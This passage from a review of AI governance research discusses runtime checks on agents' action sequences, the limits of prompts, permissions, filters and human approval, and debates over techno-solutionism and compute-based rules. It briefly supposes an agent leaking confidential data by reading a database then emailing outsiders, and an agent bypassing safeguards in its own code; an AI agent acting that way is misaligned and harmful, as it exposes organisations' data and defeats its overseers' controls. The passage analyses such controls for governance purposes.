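Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that many violations arise from a sequence of permitted actions. An agent may have permission to read a confidential database and permission to send email. If it reads the database and then emails someone outside the company, it may have leaked the data, although neither action breaks a rule by itself. They propose that a system outside the agent should check every action before the agent takes it:

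v = f(a, h, s, o)

Here a is the agent's identity, h is the history of its actions on the task, s is the next action it proposes, and o is the state of the wider organisation, including what other agents have done. The result, v, is the probability that the action would break a policy. A simple policy could set v to 1 if the history includes access to a confidential database and the next action is sending an external email, and to 0 otherwise. When v is 1, the system could block the email or ask a person to approve it.

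Existing controls don't handle such sequences well. Instructions in a prompt make a violation less likely but can't prevent it. Ordinary access permissions usually don't account for what the agent did earlier, and content filters examine one message at a time. An agent that can write code may be able to bypass safeguards built into its own program. Human approval helps, but reviewers may face too many requests or see only the last of several suspicious steps.

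The argument for checking sequences is convincing, but Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments, and two of the three researchers are affiliated with the company Kyvvu. A policy can catch only the sequences its writers thought to describe, and Kaptein and colleagues list estimating risk accurately as an open problem.

Ansari's inference taxonomy classifies controls on agents' actions as a currently deployable enforcement mechanism. Many of the products it cites check that a tool call has the correct format, but a correctly formatted email can still contain confidential data. Ansari considered a separate entry for tracking restricted information as it moves between tools, which could catch this leak, but merged it into the broader entries on permissions and tool use. A regulator can't tell from the merged entry's rating whether this tracking, which is harder, is ready.

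### Do technical schemes crowd out political choices?

Critics use the term "techno-solutionism" for relying on technical fixes for social problems, many of which are disputes about values. In AI governance, they worry that experts will decide what to measure before the public has decided what to restrict. Under the hypothetical rule, somebody has to choose the compute cap, the excluded dataset and the acceptable rate of harmful answers. Even a perfect proof of compliance wouldn't show that these were the right choices, or that the right people made them.

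Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this danger, including the risk that technical fixes will escape democratic oversight and create new problems. They reply that solving every problem in their catalogue would not solve AI governance, because some questions are mainly political, such as how to include the countries that AI affects in international decisions. They take no position on whether governments should adopt the tools they describe, but argue that technical progress would make governance more robust overall.

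Political choices can go wrong without technical advice. For example, several governments have promoted watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content, although it is unclear whether current methods can do what those governments want. Before lawmakers depend on a rule, technical research can show them that it may not work.

This reply answers the claim that technical work is useless, but only partly answers the concern that it crowds out other work. Researchers and funders have limited time, and a detailed list of technical problems may draw them away from questions that are harder to put in a table. Staying neutral about which tools governments should use doesn't prevent this.

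The choice of what to govern also affects which countries can govern it. Ansari cites research by Lehdonvirta and colleagues on how unevenly computing power is distributed. Countries with few or no advanced data centres can do little to influence AI through rules on training compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari argues that much of the world has effective leverage only over how companies deploy models. An international scheme based mainly on training would therefore give those countries little power, even if every mechanism in it worked.
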